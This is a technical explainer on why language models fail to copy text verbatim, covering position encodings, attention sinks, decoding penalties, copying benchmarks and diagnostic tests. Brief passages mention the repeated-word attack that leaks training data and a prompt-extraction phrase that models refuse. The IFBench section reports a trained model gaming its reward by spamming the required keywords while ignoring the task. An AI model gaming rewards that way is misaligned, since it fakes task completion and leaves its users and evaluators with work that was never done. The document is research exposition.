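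Guo and colleagues trained small models on strings of up to 2,000 letters. A tenth of the training strings repeated a single letter, and another 80% consisted of blocks, so the models had plenty of practice with repetition. A copy counted as correct only if the most probable token was right at every step, including the end marker. The table shows accuracy on strings close to the maximum training length, averaged over three training runs per model. ALiBi is an encoding that reduces attention to distant tokens, and VO rotation is the researchers' version of a method that Jianlin Su described in 2025.

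| Position encoding | Random letters | Blocks of one letter | One letter throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 0.0% | 4.9% |
| ALiBi | 99.7% | 92.7% | 12.2% |
| RoPE | 97.2% | 80.9% | 25.7% |
| VO rotation | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The RoPE result for strings of one repeated letter varied greatly between runs, with a standard deviation of 36.7 percentage points. But the models with standard encodings still failed on most of these strings, even though they had trained on the same task they were tested on, with no penalty on repetition.

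Fine-tuning doesn't remove the problem from pretrained models either. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to copy unevenly mixed binary strings, and it still failed. They also pretrained a 1.4-billion-parameter RoPE model on web text and fine-tuned it on 200,000 copying examples of up to about 1,000 tokens. It then copied 99.6% of strings of about that length, 26.8% of strings twice as long and none four times as long. Fine-tuning that rewards exact copies should weaken a learned aversion to repetition, and there is no obvious reason for the aversion to return just beyond the training length.

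### Why a model may never stop

Guo and colleagues also proved that some transformers cannot both copy a long run of identical tokens and stop at the right point. The proof depends on rounding. Suppose a calculator keeps three significant digits and adds 1 repeatedly. Once the total reaches 1,000, adding 1 gives 1,001, which rounds back to 1,000, so the total stops changing.

An attention head computes a weighted average by adding up information from earlier tokens. In a long run of identical tokens, the head keeps adding the same amount, and rounding eventually stops the sums from changing. Another identical token then leaves the layer's output unchanged. The same happens in each later layer, until the logits for the next token stop changing too.

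Suppose the logits stop changing after 200 identical tokens and the source contains 300. To copy the source correctly, the model must write the token again after writing it 299 times. Its logits are the same after 300, so it keeps writing the token until it runs out of context. Even with wider layers, it can avoid this only by making an error earlier, such as stopping too soon.

This resembles the overruns of the leading models, but the proof does not cover most of those models. It applies to transformers that have no position encoding, or whose only position information is an adjustment to attention that becomes constant at long distances. RoPE meets neither condition. The proof also assumes that the computer adds the numbers one at a time and rounds after each step.

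The proof also applies only to strings much longer than some that models failed to copy. With p-bit numbers, its guarantee that the logits stop changing holds only after at least 2^p repeats per layer. For 16-bit numbers that is 65,536 repeats per layer, while Qwen3.5 failed on some strings of 300 letters. Rounding could have an effect earlier, but Guo and colleagues did not show that it caused the leading models' errors.

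### Better position encodings

If models fail because they lose their place, better information about position should help. Both groups tested this by changing the position encoding.

Wen and colleagues arranged text in a grid using 2D-RoPE, a version of RoPE that gives each token a row and a column instead of a single position number. Each line break starts a new row. If the source is on one line and the copy on another, each copied token is in the same column as its original, or a fixed number of columns away. The model therefore no longer needs the source's length to locate the next token to copy.

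Among models trained only to copy, a one-layer model with 2D-RoPE trained on strings of up to 100 digits copied strings over 1,000 times as long without error. The advantage of 2D-RoPE was smaller but still large in language models. The table shows the share of unevenly mixed binary strings that the 1.4-billion-parameter models copied correctly after fine-tuning.

| Position encoding | About 1,000 tokens | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
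|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 99.6% | 26.8% | 0% | 0% |
| 2D-RoPE | 100% | 100% | 92.0% | 61.8% |

Average scores on common-sense reasoning tests were similar, at 45.9% for RoPE and 46.8% for 2D-RoPE. The results for nested strings are less certain because the paper gives conflicting figures. For the 1.4-billion-parameter 2D-RoPE model at 8,000 tokens, the main results list 87.3% accuracy, while the appendix lists 1.8% for the same model and learning rate.

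Wen and colleagues also report that their fine-tuned models copied better than the leading models, but the comparison gives 2D-RoPE an advantage because the leading models had no special training for the task. 2D-RoPE depends on line breaks, but a variant called Auto-2D-RoPE learns the rows and columns by itself. The variant still worked when the researchers replaced the line break with an asterisk.

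Neither experiment involved copying a source with many lines. When a model copies a contract, the number of rows between a line and its copy would depend on how many lines the contract has, so the original problem could return. The teacher's fifty lines would still require counting rows.

Guo and colleagues instead gave their models four repeating counters. Their version of VO rotation encodes a token's distance from the start of the source or copy as its remainders after division by 5, 7, 11 and 13. The 300th letter has the remainders 0, 6, 3 and 1, and the 301st has 1, 0, 4 and 2. Positions less than 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 = 5,005 apart never share all four remainders. After writing 300 letters, the model can attend to the place in the source with the next set of remainders. It then writes the letter it finds there, or stops if it finds the end marker.

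The VO models had two layers and the models with standard encodings had six, but the VO models trained for somewhat longer. The VO models made no errors on the tested strings of up to 2,000 letters, the maximum length in training. On strings of 2,008 to 5,000 letters, their average accuracy was at least 98% for each type of string. At 5,008 letters, just past the point where the remainders repeat, accuracy on random strings fell to 0.35%.

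This collapse came where the counters should start to confuse two places, which is good evidence that the models were copying by position. Accuracy on strings of one letter stayed higher in two of the three training runs, at 73% and 91%. Confusing two places that contain the same letter doesn't cause an error unless the model mistakes a letter for the end marker.

These results show that a different position encoding can remove the errors in small models. Guo and colleagues have not yet tested VO rotation in a full language model, and outside researchers cannot change the encoding of the leading models to see whether their errors would disappear.

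### Repeating a single word

Some models fail in another way when a user asks them to repeat one word many times. After a while they switch to unrelated text, which sometimes includes passages memorized from their training data. Nasr and colleagues described this behaviour in 2023. In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) traced it to attention sinks.

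An attention sink is a token that receives far more attention than its content warrants. It is usually the first token in the text, and earlier research found that it helps models write fluently. Yona and colleagues found that Llama 2 creates the sink in two steps. The first attention layer marks the first token, which is recognizable because it has no earlier tokens to attend to. A neuron in a later layer then adds very large values to the marked token's internal representation, and the layers after it attend strongly to that token.

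A long run of one word interferes with the first step. Attending to hundreds of identical tokens gives almost the same result as attending to one, so the layer marks the repeated tokens as if each were the first. They become attention sinks too, and the output no longer matches the request. Yona and colleagues proved that, as the run grows, the model's representation of the run's last token approaches that of the same token alone.

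The number of repeats needed to create a sink varied between models:

| Model | Repeats |
|---|---|
| Llama 1, 7B | 450 |
| Llama 2, 7B | 1,000 |
| Mistral 7B | 1,200 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 4,000 |

Yona and colleagues then set the neuron's value for every token after the first to its value at the second token. This patch stopped the failure in their examples and changed scores on five standard tests by less than two percentage points in the three models they checked. They did not measure how often the patched models could complete a long repetition, so the examples show that the neuron matters but not how much of the problem it explains. Some words, such as "dust", did not create sinks in Llama 2.

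An attention sink can produce errors that look like an aversion to repetition. In one example, Llama 1's output moves from "poem" to "poems", "poetry" and "rhymes", which resembles deliberate variation. But the output then repeats "rhyming" over and over, which such an aversion would discourage. Llama 1 also had no preference tuning.

Attention sinks are unlikely to explain the other failures on repetitive text. The teacher's fifty lines contain about 350 tokens, but no token immediately follows itself, and 300 identical letters may be only 75 tokens. Both are shorter than the lengths in the table, although Yona and colleagues saw Pythia-12B switch to unrelated text after 50 repeats of "as". All of these models are several generations old, and nobody has published the same analysis for the models that failed in the 2026 tests.

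Developers also have a reason to block long repetitions, which can make a model leak training data. Yona and colleagues discuss a filter that detects these repetitions, but found that it would miss related attacks that use different tokens to similar effect. The filter would also block harmless requests for repetition, and a user might mistake the refusal for a trained aversion.

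## Tests of exact copying on documents and instructions

Users are more likely to need a copy of a contract clause or a block of code than of 300 identical letters, and models often make mistakes when copying clauses and code too. In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) measured how often models copy such text exactly and built a decoding method, CopyGen, that prevents many of the errors.

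### Contracts, papers, code and keys

Their benchmark has four tasks. In each one the model receives a source text and an explicit instruction to preserve its wording.

- Contracts (141 tests): extract named clauses from company contracts and return them in JSON, a structured data format.
- Scientific papers (145 tests): return the passage that describes, for example, a laboratory procedure.
- Code (229 tests): briefly explain a block of Python, then quote it.
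- Random keys (250 tests): reproduce a long made-up string in the format of a private encryption key.

An output counts as correct only if it matches the expected text exactly, ignoring blank lines and spaces at either end and some indentation differences in code. The researchers used greedy decoding for the open models and mention no repetition penalty. They then fine-tuned three of the models on more examples of each task.

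| Model | Contracts | Papers | Code | Random keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 5.7% | 68.3% | 54.1% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned | 90.1% | 84.8% | 97.4% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.3% | 77.2% | 80.3% | 67.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 96.5% | 94.5% | 97.8% | 90.0% |
| Ministral-8B | 19.1% | 41.4% | 96.1% | 42.8% |
| Ministral-8B, fine-tuned | 98.6% | 92.4% | 99.6% | 98.0% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 33.3% | 80.0% | 65.5% | 81.2% |
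| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 41.8% | 80.0% | 90.8% | 78.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 56.0% | 77.2% | 97.4% | 99.2% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro copied almost every random key but failed on 44% of the contracts. Since it can copy a long string, most of its contract failures probably come from choosing and formatting the clauses. The answer must keep headings, numbering and line breaks inside a JSON string. In the published example, it must also keep "201380721_5", apparently a document number from a page footer that interrupts a sentence. A model that left the number out would fail the test, even though its clause would be easier to read.

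The papers task may have a similar problem. In its published example, the source contains a citation number that the expected answer omits, so a perfect copy would count as wrong. If many of the tests have this flaw, it would help explain why four models of very different strength all scored between 77% and 80%.

The fine-tuning results support this reading of the contract scores. Qwen3-4B went from 5.7% to 90.1% after one pass through 658 examples. That is very little training for a new skill, so the model could probably copy the clauses already and mainly learned what the answer should look like. Fine-tuning would also weaken an aversion to repetition, so the improvement alone doesn't rule one out. But an aversion strong enough to make Ministral fail on four fifths of the contracts should also have made it fail on code, because code is full of repetition. In the published example, the same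 13-word error message appears twice in the block to copy. Ministral copied 96.1% of the code blocks before any fine-tuning.

By contrast, fine-tuning on 2,250 random keys raised Qwen3-4B's score on copying them by only 2.4 percentage points. Since this training rewarded literal copying, the remaining errors seem to come from a lack of ability. Ministral's score on the same task rose from 42.8% to 98.0%, so it already had the ability, or nearly had it, before the training.

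The wording of the request also affects how well the model copies. Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B two paraphrases of each instruction and a version that asked for the answer inside tags. On the papers task, one paraphrase lowered the score from 77.2% to 55.9%. On code, the variants scored between 71.2% and 89.5%. The model could therefore copy many of the passages it failed on if given a different instruction. Random sampling at a temperature of 0.7 made much less difference, with scores on the three document tasks staying within 1.4 points of the greedy results.

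### Errors where the copy margin is small

Zhang and colleagues also calculated Qwen3-8B's copy margin at each token. Most correctly copied tokens had a large margin, while the margins for errors clustered near zero. When the model wrote a plausible wrong token, the right one was usually only slightly behind. When it copied past the stopping point, the next source token was only slightly ahead of the token that should have ended the copy. Under greedy decoding, an error alone shows which token was ahead, but not how small the gap was.

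In one published case, a key contained the letters "IPv" and the model wrote "Ipv". The model copied the tokens on either side correctly, but the margin was just below zero at the error. In another, the model had to extract a procedure from a biology paper but stopped after the first sentence. The margin turned negative at "Control", the first word of the next sentence. The surrounding text gives little help in either place, because the next letter of a random string is unpredictable and any full stop could end the passage.

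Even rare errors spoil many long copies. If a model gets each token right 99.9% of the time, and the errors are independent, it will copy a 500-token passage without error only about 61% of the time.

This pattern also helps predict which tokens a decoding penalty would change. A penalty of 1.5 applied only to the source token reverses the choice wherever the margin was between 0 and 1.5. The margins below are invented for illustration.

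| Place in the copy | Margin without penalty | Margin with penalty | Result of the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of a common phrase | 12 | 10.5 | No change |
| Unusual capital letter in a key | 0.8 | −0.7 | Wrong letter |
| First word of a new sentence | 1.2 | −0.3 | Copy stops early |
| First source word after the requested passage | 0.5 | −1.0 | Overrun prevented |

A mild penalty would therefore leave most of a document intact and add errors in the places where models already make them. A reader who found one wrong capital letter could not tell whether a penalty caused it. The penalty could improve some copies by preventing overruns, so its effect on exact match depends on which errors are more common.

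One experiment in the study comes close to varying an aversion. Once Qwen3-8B had written five tokens in a row that matched the source, the researchers added 1 to the copy margin of each following source token. If the model had an aversion that lowered every source token by up to one logit relative to its rival, this would cancel it. The number of correct answers rose only slightly:

| Task | Failures before | Net reduction after adding 1 |
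|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 118 of 141 | 1 |
| Papers | 33 of 145 | 1 |
| Code | 45 of 229 | 7 |
| Random keys | 82 of 250 | 10 |

As a comparison, the researchers doubled the margin, which cannot change which token is ahead. That fixed one code block and one key, so at most a few of the gains have other causes. A weak, uniform aversion therefore explains few of this model's failures. The experiment doesn't rule out a stronger aversion, which would need a larger correction. Adding 1 also makes the model more likely to continue past the end of the text, so the net figures may leave out copies in which the change fixed an earlier error but caused an overrun.

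### How CopyGen works

A fixed correction works poorly because the model has to be pushed towards the source in the middle of a passage and away from it at the end. CopyGen tells these situations apart with three small networks that take the language model's internal state as input. The language model's weights stay unchanged.

1. Triggering. CopyGen finds the longest run of tokens at the end of the output that also occurs in the source. If the run has fewer than five tokens, the model generates text as usual. Otherwise the first network decides whether to start copying.
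2. Proposing. The second network predicts how many further tokens to copy. For Qwen3-8B on the papers task, the median proposal was 197 tokens.
3. Verifying. The language model processes the proposed tokens and computes the copy margin for each. The third network adds a correction between −8 and 8. CopyGen then outputs the proposed tokens up to the first one whose corrected margin is not above zero. The median accepted run in the same test was 140 tokens.

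The third network learns from tokens that belong in the copy and tokens just past its end. Its training pushes the corrected margin above 1 for the first group and below −1 for the second. Each example has the weight

1 / (1 + e^(yΔ))

where Δ is the original margin, and y is 1 for a token that belongs in the copy and −1 for one past the end. A correct token with a margin of 10 has a weight of about 0.00005, while one with a margin of −0.5 has a weight of 0.62. The training therefore concentrates on the few tokens the model is likely to get wrong. Giving every token the same weight lowered Qwen3-8B's average score from 77.0% to 63.7%. Removing the correction altogether lowered it to 60.5%, almost the same as without CopyGen.

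| Model with CopyGen | Contracts | Papers | Code | Random keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.5% | 84.8% | 55.0% | 74.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned | 90.8% | 85.5% | 98.7% | 90.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.8% | 86.2% | 96.5% | 90.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 96.5% | 94.5% | 98.3% | 96.8% |
| Ministral-8B | 22.7% | 88.3% | 96.5% | 100% |
| Ministral-8B, fine-tuned | 98.6% | 92.4% | 100% | 100% |

CopyGen also made the untuned models about 15 times as fast on average, because it can output a long run of tokens in one step.

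CopyGen does nothing until five tokens match the source, so it cannot correct an answer that opens with a refusal or a remark such as "Here is the key". It corrected all 143 keys that Ministral had got wrong, so each of those answers must have begun as a proper copy and gone wrong later.

On contracts, however, CopyGen raised Ministral's number of correct answers only from 27 to 32, while fine-tuning raised it to 139. Most of the contract errors therefore seem to come from something other than copying.

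CopyGen might help less with repetitive documents, which the benchmark does not test separately. When the recent output matches several places in the source, CopyGen tries them and uses the one that yields the most accepted tokens. In a contract with near-identical clauses, that could be the wrong place.

### Copying items in instruction-following tests

General tests of instruction following also include some copying. IFEval, which Zhou and colleagues published in 2023, has an instruction to repeat the request unchanged before answering it. Its successor is IFBench, which Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*. It has 58 types of instruction, three of which involve copying:

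- repeat the request with its first word changed, without answering it
- output only a given sentence and ignore all other requests
- copy the words between two numbered positions in the text

All three tests measure something besides copying. The first two require the model to leave a question unanswered, contrary to most of its training, and the third requires it to count words. Failure on any of them would therefore be weak evidence of an aversion to repetition.

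Models do much worse on IFBench than on IFEval. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) report in *Replay Failures as Successes* that GPT-4.1 scored 87.8% on IFEval and 39.5% on IFBench, and Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 89.3% and 36.1%. But these are overall scores, and most of the instructions concern things other than copying, such as palindromes or the number of words in a sentence. Pyatkin and colleagues break some results down by category but don't include copying.

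A separate copying score would also be imprecise. IFBench has 300 prompts, so about 15 would involve copying if the types were equally common. *ComplexIF* (2026), a newer benchmark that uses IFBench for comparison, gives a margin of error of 5.6 points either way for a score near 45% on all 300 IFBench prompts. With 15 prompts, the margin would be about 25 points.

The training data that accompany IFBench are more relevant to requested repetition. They contain 29 further types of instruction, five of which involve copying or repeating. One is to repeat the request a given number of times, separated by six asterisks. Others forbid repetition, for example by allowing each word only once. A program checks whether the answer follows the instruction, so the same repetitive text can earn a reward for one prompt but not another.

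Reinforcement learning on these instructions and those from IFEval raised an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model's IFBench score from 25.5% to 44.6%. Pyatkin and colleagues report that copying also improved, but give no figures.

The training could also make a model repeat itself too much. One prompt contained a word problem about a flower shop and required at least 972 words, certain keywords, and the word "interview" at least five times. A trained model ignored the problem and wrote the required words over and over. If earlier training had made the model averse to repetition, the new rewards had overcome that aversion.

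To correct this, the researchers added a reward model that judges general quality. An answer that follows the instructions gains 1 point if the reward model scores it above a threshold and loses 0.5 if not. If following the instruction earns 1 point, the possible totals are:

| Answer | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Follows the instruction, high quality score | 2 |
| Follows the instruction, low quality score | 0.5 |
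| Does not follow the instruction | 0 |

With these rewards, a correct copy that gets a low score from the reward model still earns more than a wrong one. Even so, the model trained this way reached only 30% on IFBench, compared with 44.6% without the reward model. It scored higher on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general answer quality, at 31.6 against 21.3. This suggests that a preference for generally good answers can conflict with following instructions literally, although the two runs may have differed in other ways. Without separate scores for copying, it is unclear whether copying suffered.

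### Unrequested changes in delegated editing

When people ask a model to edit a document, they also rely on it to copy the rest exactly. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested this with DELEGATE-52, a benchmark of real documents from 52 fields of work, including accounting, music notation and programming.

Their method needs no reference answers because each edit has a reverse. For example, the model splits an accounting ledger into one file per type of expense, then merges the files back into a single ledger in date order. A perfect model would end up with the original document. The researchers chained ten such round trips, or 20 edits, and compared the result with the original after each round trip. The documents had 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, and the model also received 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related but unnecessary material.

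| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% |

These were the three best of the 19 models and one of the weakest. On average, the 19 models lost about half of the content after 20 edits.

The scores measure content rather than exact wording, so a document could score 100% without being a verbatim copy. In a recipe, 0.2 kg of butter counts as the same as 200 g, but 800 g lowers the score sharply. The losses also include mistakes in the edits themselves, such as putting an expense in the wrong file, so they overstate how much the models changed text that should have stayed the same.

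Python was the only field in which most models (17 of 19) preserved the documents almost perfectly. Because code is so repetitive, an aversion to repetition should have made Python one of the harder fields. This is only weak evidence against an aversion, since developers train models heavily on code and a strong skill at it could outweigh the aversion.

In principle, a model can avoid copying by using tools that change only part of a file. Laban and colleagues gave four models tools for reading and writing files and running code. After 20 edits, the models scored 6 points lower on average than they did without the tools. They tended to write out files themselves instead of running code to change them, so they still had to reproduce the text token by token.

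### CopyBench and its repetition penalty

None of these studies compares copying with and without a repetition penalty, but *COPYBENCH* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2024), which tests a different kind of copying, used a penalty throughout. It measured how often models reproduce copyrighted books they have memorised. The test gave each model 200 words from a novel and compared its continuation with the next 50 words of the book. A continuation counted as a literal copy if it scored above 0.8 on a measure of how many words the two texts share in the same order.

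CopyBench used greedy decoding with a repetition penalty of 1.1 in all experiments, to stop the smaller models from falling into loops. With the same penalty, models in Staruch and Graliński's grammar-correction tests made many more wrong edits. CopyBench's measure tolerates a few changed words, but one change can have larger consequences when a model recites from memory, because the original is not in the prompt and the model has only its own altered text to continue from.

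The published rates may therefore be too low, and the penalty may also distort comparisons between models. Llama 3 70B copied literally in 10.5% of cases, and its instruction-tuned version in 0.2%. Some of that difference could come from the penalty, since fine-tuning can make a model more sensitive to it. Chen and colleagues report no run without the penalty, so we can't tell how much of the difference, if any, it caused.

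Much of the difference could also be deliberate, since developers have legal reasons to train models not to recite books. That training could make a model less likely to copy text even when the user supplies it, and the user might mistake this for an aversion to repetition.

Decoding rules can have the same effect. Chen and colleagues also tested MemFree decoding, which rejects any token that would complete a run of words from a list of protected books. It reduced Llama 3 70B's copying rate from 10.5% to 0.6%. If a user pasted in a page from one of those books and asked for an exact copy, this rule would prevent it.

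## Finding the cause of a failed copy

Benchmarks measure how often models fail to copy a text exactly, but it is rarely possible to tell the cause from the error alone. If a paragraph is missing, a penalty may have ended the answer early, training may have made the model abbreviate, or the model may have lost its place in the text.

The cause can be hidden in three ways. The user may be unable to see the settings. The model has no access to the sampler, the program that picks its tokens, so it cannot report what the sampler did. The answer may not show that the copy differs from the source.

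### Settings the user cannot see

Many open models come with a file of generation settings that their developer recommends. According to vLLM's *OpenAI-Compatible Server*, a vLLM server applies this file by default, and the file can override vLLM's own values for "certain sampling parameters". Modular says its serving software uses the values in a request first, then those in the model's file, then the software's defaults. In Modular's software, the file can set a repetition penalty.

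Leaving a penalty out of a request therefore doesn't always turn it off. To make sure the penalties are off, a tester has to send a repetition penalty of 1.0, and presence and frequency penalties of 0, with every request. An operator can also start vLLM with an option that ignores the model's file. vLLM also applies any length limit in that file to all requests, so a copy of a long contract would stop at that limit.

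Some settings directly prevent copying from the prompt. Hugging Face offers a version of n-gram blocking that bans only n-grams found in the prompt, to make chatbots more talkative. In its example, Alice writes "I love cats" and asks what Bob loves. A small model makes Bob repeat Alice's words by default, but when two-token runs from the prompt are blocked, Bob answers "My cats are very cute."

A system prompt, which contains an app developer's standing instructions to the model, can also change a copy. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* suggests a prompt that tells the model to avoid words such as "delve", "leverage" and "importantly". A model that followed this instruction while copying a report would replace those words. A user who could not see the system prompt might wrongly attribute the changes to a trained aversion.

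### What commercial interfaces accept

The older of OpenAI's two main interfaces for programmers, documented in *Create chat completion*, still has presence and frequency penalties that range from −2 to 2. OpenAI describes the frequency penalty as "decreasing the model's likelihood to repeat the same line verbatim", though some users want that repetition. OpenAI also warns that newer reasoning models may not support every setting. *Create a model response*, which documents the newer interface, lists temperature and top-p but no penalties.

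Programmers' reports differ on whether OpenAI's models accept presence and frequency penalties. A post on OpenAI's forum, *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models*, mentions both as undocumented settings in the newer interface, for models with reasoning switched off. In siva01's bug report for Drupal, a system for building websites, another developer wrote that OpenAI's 5.x models allow neither. The two may have used different models or reasoning settings. According to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol do not let users switch reasoning off. If the penalties work only without reasoning, users of these models cannot set either one.

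Anthropic's list of request settings for Ruby programmers includes no repetition penalty, and models released after Claude Opus 4.6 do not accept top-p either. There is less information about Google's Gemini. Nette's *Options and Reasoning Effort*, a guide to a programming library, reports that Gemini ignores temperature without returning an error, but it does not cover penalties.

OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, ignores the temperature setting for Claude Opus 4.7 without returning an error. If an interface ignored a penalty on repetition in the same way, the answers with and without it would look alike, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the penalty was harmless.

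To test whether an interface applies the frequency penalty, one can set it to its maximum of 2 and ask for fifty identical lines. Each line would lower the logit of every repeated token by 2, which should break most loops within about ten lines. If all fifty lines are correct, the interface probably isn't applying the penalty.

These documents are for programmers and do not cover the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini apps. The companies do not appear to publish the sampling settings, penalties or stopping rules their apps use. Even where a programmer cannot set a penalty, the company could be applying one.

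### Rules that stop an answer

vLLM has an option that ends an answer when a pattern repeats, and it can cut the teacher's fifty lines short if an app turns it on. A pattern can be as short as one token unless the app sets a longer minimum. With a limit of three repeats, a copied contract could therefore end at the first signature line, where a row of underscores may take three or more identical tokens.

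These stops are easy to recognise because they come after the same number of lines whether the teacher asks for ten or fifty, and the answer contains no ellipsis or closing remark.

Stop strings, which end the answer as soon as the model writes them, can also cut a copy short. vLLM leaves them out of the output by default, so if an app uses "END" as a stop string and the contract has a section called "ENDORSEMENTS", the copy ends just before that heading.

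Other filters sit between the user and the model. F5's *Repetition Detect* describes one that looks for large amounts of repeated content in an input, which can be a sign of an attack. The sample configuration does not reject such inputs, but if an operator turned rejection on, a user who pasted in a repetitive table might get an error before the model read it.

### Why the model's own explanation is weak evidence

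A penalty acts after the model has calculated its logits, and the model then receives only the token that the sampler picked. If a penalty has changed "in spite of" to "despite", the model continues from "despite" and has no record that the original wording had a higher logit.

The model may detect the change, since both the source and the copy are in its context. But the text would look the same whether a trained aversion to repetition or a random draw during sampling caused the error, so the model cannot tell which one did. If the user asks why it changed the wording, its explanation is a guess. A model's statement that it dislikes repetition is also weak evidence of a trained aversion, because the model has no access to its weights or training history.

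The user can find every change with a program that compares the source and the copy character by character. Without one, a changed word in a long contract is easy to miss.

The data returned with an answer can also show whether it was cut short. OpenAI's newer interface marks an answer as incomplete if it reached the length limit or a content filter stopped it. Reasoning counts towards that limit, so a model can reach it before writing any visible text and return an empty answer. A copy with a paraphrased or missing clause usually ends normally, so it isn't marked as incomplete.

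### Policy reasons for refusing to reproduce text

Developers also have reasons, such as copyright, to stop models from reproducing certain texts, and these have little to do with an aversion to repetition. A model trained not to recite books may also refuse to copy a page that the user supplies.

A copy can also fail because the system prompt is confidential. Many companies don't want users to read the instructions they give a model, so the model may refuse to "repeat everything above". A user who only wanted an earlier message back could get the same refusal. Developers have also limited requests for endless repetition after researchers found that such requests could make a model reveal some of its training data.

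Some refusals are visible in the data returned with an answer. According to Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, safety classifiers screen requests to Fable 5.1. When they decline a request, the interface returns "refusal" as the reason for stopping, along with a category. An app can then send the request to another model, so the copy may come from a model the user did not choose. If the model itself writes that it can't reproduce the text, the response may not carry that label.

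A tester can check for a policy refusal by replacing the text with harmless new text of the same length and structure. A copyright policy should not affect a made-up contract, but a repetition penalty or an aversion to repetition should affect it as much as the original.

### What each cause predicts

The table shows the errors that each cause should produce and a change that should remove them.

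| Cause | Typical error | Where it appears | Change that should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding penalty | A synonym or stray space, or an early stop | Where the copy margin is small, or after many repeats if the penalty grows | Switching the penalty off |
| Trained aversion to repetition | Drifting wording or an early stop | In repeated text, even with all penalties off | Using a version of the model from before the training |
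| Taste against boilerplate | An ellipsis, placeholder or summary | After a few items, where a person might abbreviate | Explaining why the full text is necessary |
| Loss of place | A skipped or duplicated passage, an early stop or an overrun | Where several parts of the source look alike, especially in long texts | Making each part distinct |
| Policy refusal | A refusal or a blocked answer | Usually before the copy begins | Using harmless text of the same form |

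The type of error helps narrow down the cause. A model that has lost its place still copies text from the source, but from the wrong part. A word that does not occur in the source is better evidence of a repetition penalty or a trained aversion to repetition. Writing more repetitions than the source contains points to loss of place, as in the tests on strings of one repeated letter.

Early stops are the least informative errors, because almost any of these causes can produce one. To find the cause, a tester has to change something and see whether the error goes away.

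Mechanical faults are worth ruling out first. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, suggests an order of checks for unwanted loops that also suits failed copies. The tester starts with greedy decoding and the correct chat format, then checks the end marker, the stop strings and the length limit, and only then tries other sampling settings.

### Switching the penalty off

The most direct test is to send the same request with a penalty on and off, keeping all other settings the same. Sampling requires a fixed seed so that both runs use the same random numbers, but greedy decoding doesn't. Once the two answers differ by one token, the model is continuing two different texts, and later differences may have nothing to do with the penalty. The tester should therefore look at the first difference and repeat the test on many passages.

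Suppose a tester has a model copy 40 passages twice, once with the penalty on and once with it off. Eight passages fail only with the penalty on, and none fails only with it off. If the penalty made no difference, each of these eight passages would be equally likely to fail in either run, and the chance that all eight would fail only with the penalty on would be 1 in 256.

Finding the cause is harder with commercial models. OpenAI has deprecated its seed setting, which never guaranteed identical results, so testers have to repeat each request many times and compare failure rates.

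With an open model, a tester can often find the cause of a single error by checking where the correct token ranked at the point where the copy first went wrong. vLLM can report token probabilities either before or after it applies penalties, and Hugging Face can return the logits from both stages in the same run.

| Correct token before penalties | Correct token after penalties | Likely cause of the error |
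|---|---|---|
| Ranked first | Not ranked first | A penalty or another rule outside the weights |
| Ranked first | Ranked first | An unlucky random draw |
| Not ranked first | Not ranked first | The weights |

The figures after penalties also reflect temperature and top-p, but neither changes which token ranks first. If the top token changes, the cause must be a penalty, a ban on certain words or a similar rule. If the correct token still ranks first but a wrong one is sampled, a penalty may still have made that error more likely by reducing the correct token's lead.

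By default, vLLM reports at most the 20 most probable tokens. Newer versions also let users request up to 128 specific tokens, which helps when the correct one is not in the top 20.

### Comparing versions of the model

If the copy still fails with every penalty off, the cause is probably in the weights. The tester can then compare the base model, which has had only pretraining, with the post-trained version.

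A base model may not follow an instruction to copy, so the tester can instead show both the base model and the post-trained version several short texts, each followed by an exact copy, and then the text to be copied. If the correct token has a smaller lead over other tokens in the post-trained version, post-training made literal copying less likely.

This result would not show which part of post-training was responsible, because post-training also teaches the model how long its answers should be, how to format them and what to refuse. Some developers publish a checkpoint, or saved version of the weights, after each stage, and comparing these would narrow down the cause. But a single stage, such as preference tuning, still changes many behaviors at once.

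A controlled experiment would be more convincing. Researchers could train two models from the same checkpoint on the same data, one with a repetition penalty in its reward and one without, and then ask both to copy the same texts. If the model trained with the penalty copied less accurately, the penalty would be the cause.

### Changing the text

Having the model copy a repetitive text and a random text of the same length shows whether length alone is the problem. The lengths should match in tokens, because a tokenizer may pack several repeated letters into one token. If the model fails on both texts, it may simply be unable to copy that much text. If it fails only on the repetitive one, it may be losing its place or avoiding repetition.

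To test whether the model lost its place or has an aversion to repetition, the tester can number the repeated lines. The numbers make each line distinct, which helps the model track its position, but the sentence after each number is as repetitive as before. If numbering fixes the copy, the model had probably lost its place. If the wording still drifts, an aversion is more likely. The tester should turn off all penalties for this test, because the numbers also interrupt the long repeated runs that DRY and n-gram blocking detect.

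Requesting different numbers of lines also helps identify the cause. A model that counts inaccurately should stop later when asked for 100 lines than when asked for 50, whereas a habitual answer length or an automatic stopping rule should end both lists at about the same point.

### Continuing a correct partial copy

In another test, the tester supplies the correct beginning of the answer and measures the probability the model gives to the next correct token. This removes the effect of earlier mistakes and skips the opening of the answer, where most refusals occur. If a model refuses to begin a copy but gives every later token a high probability, it can copy the text.

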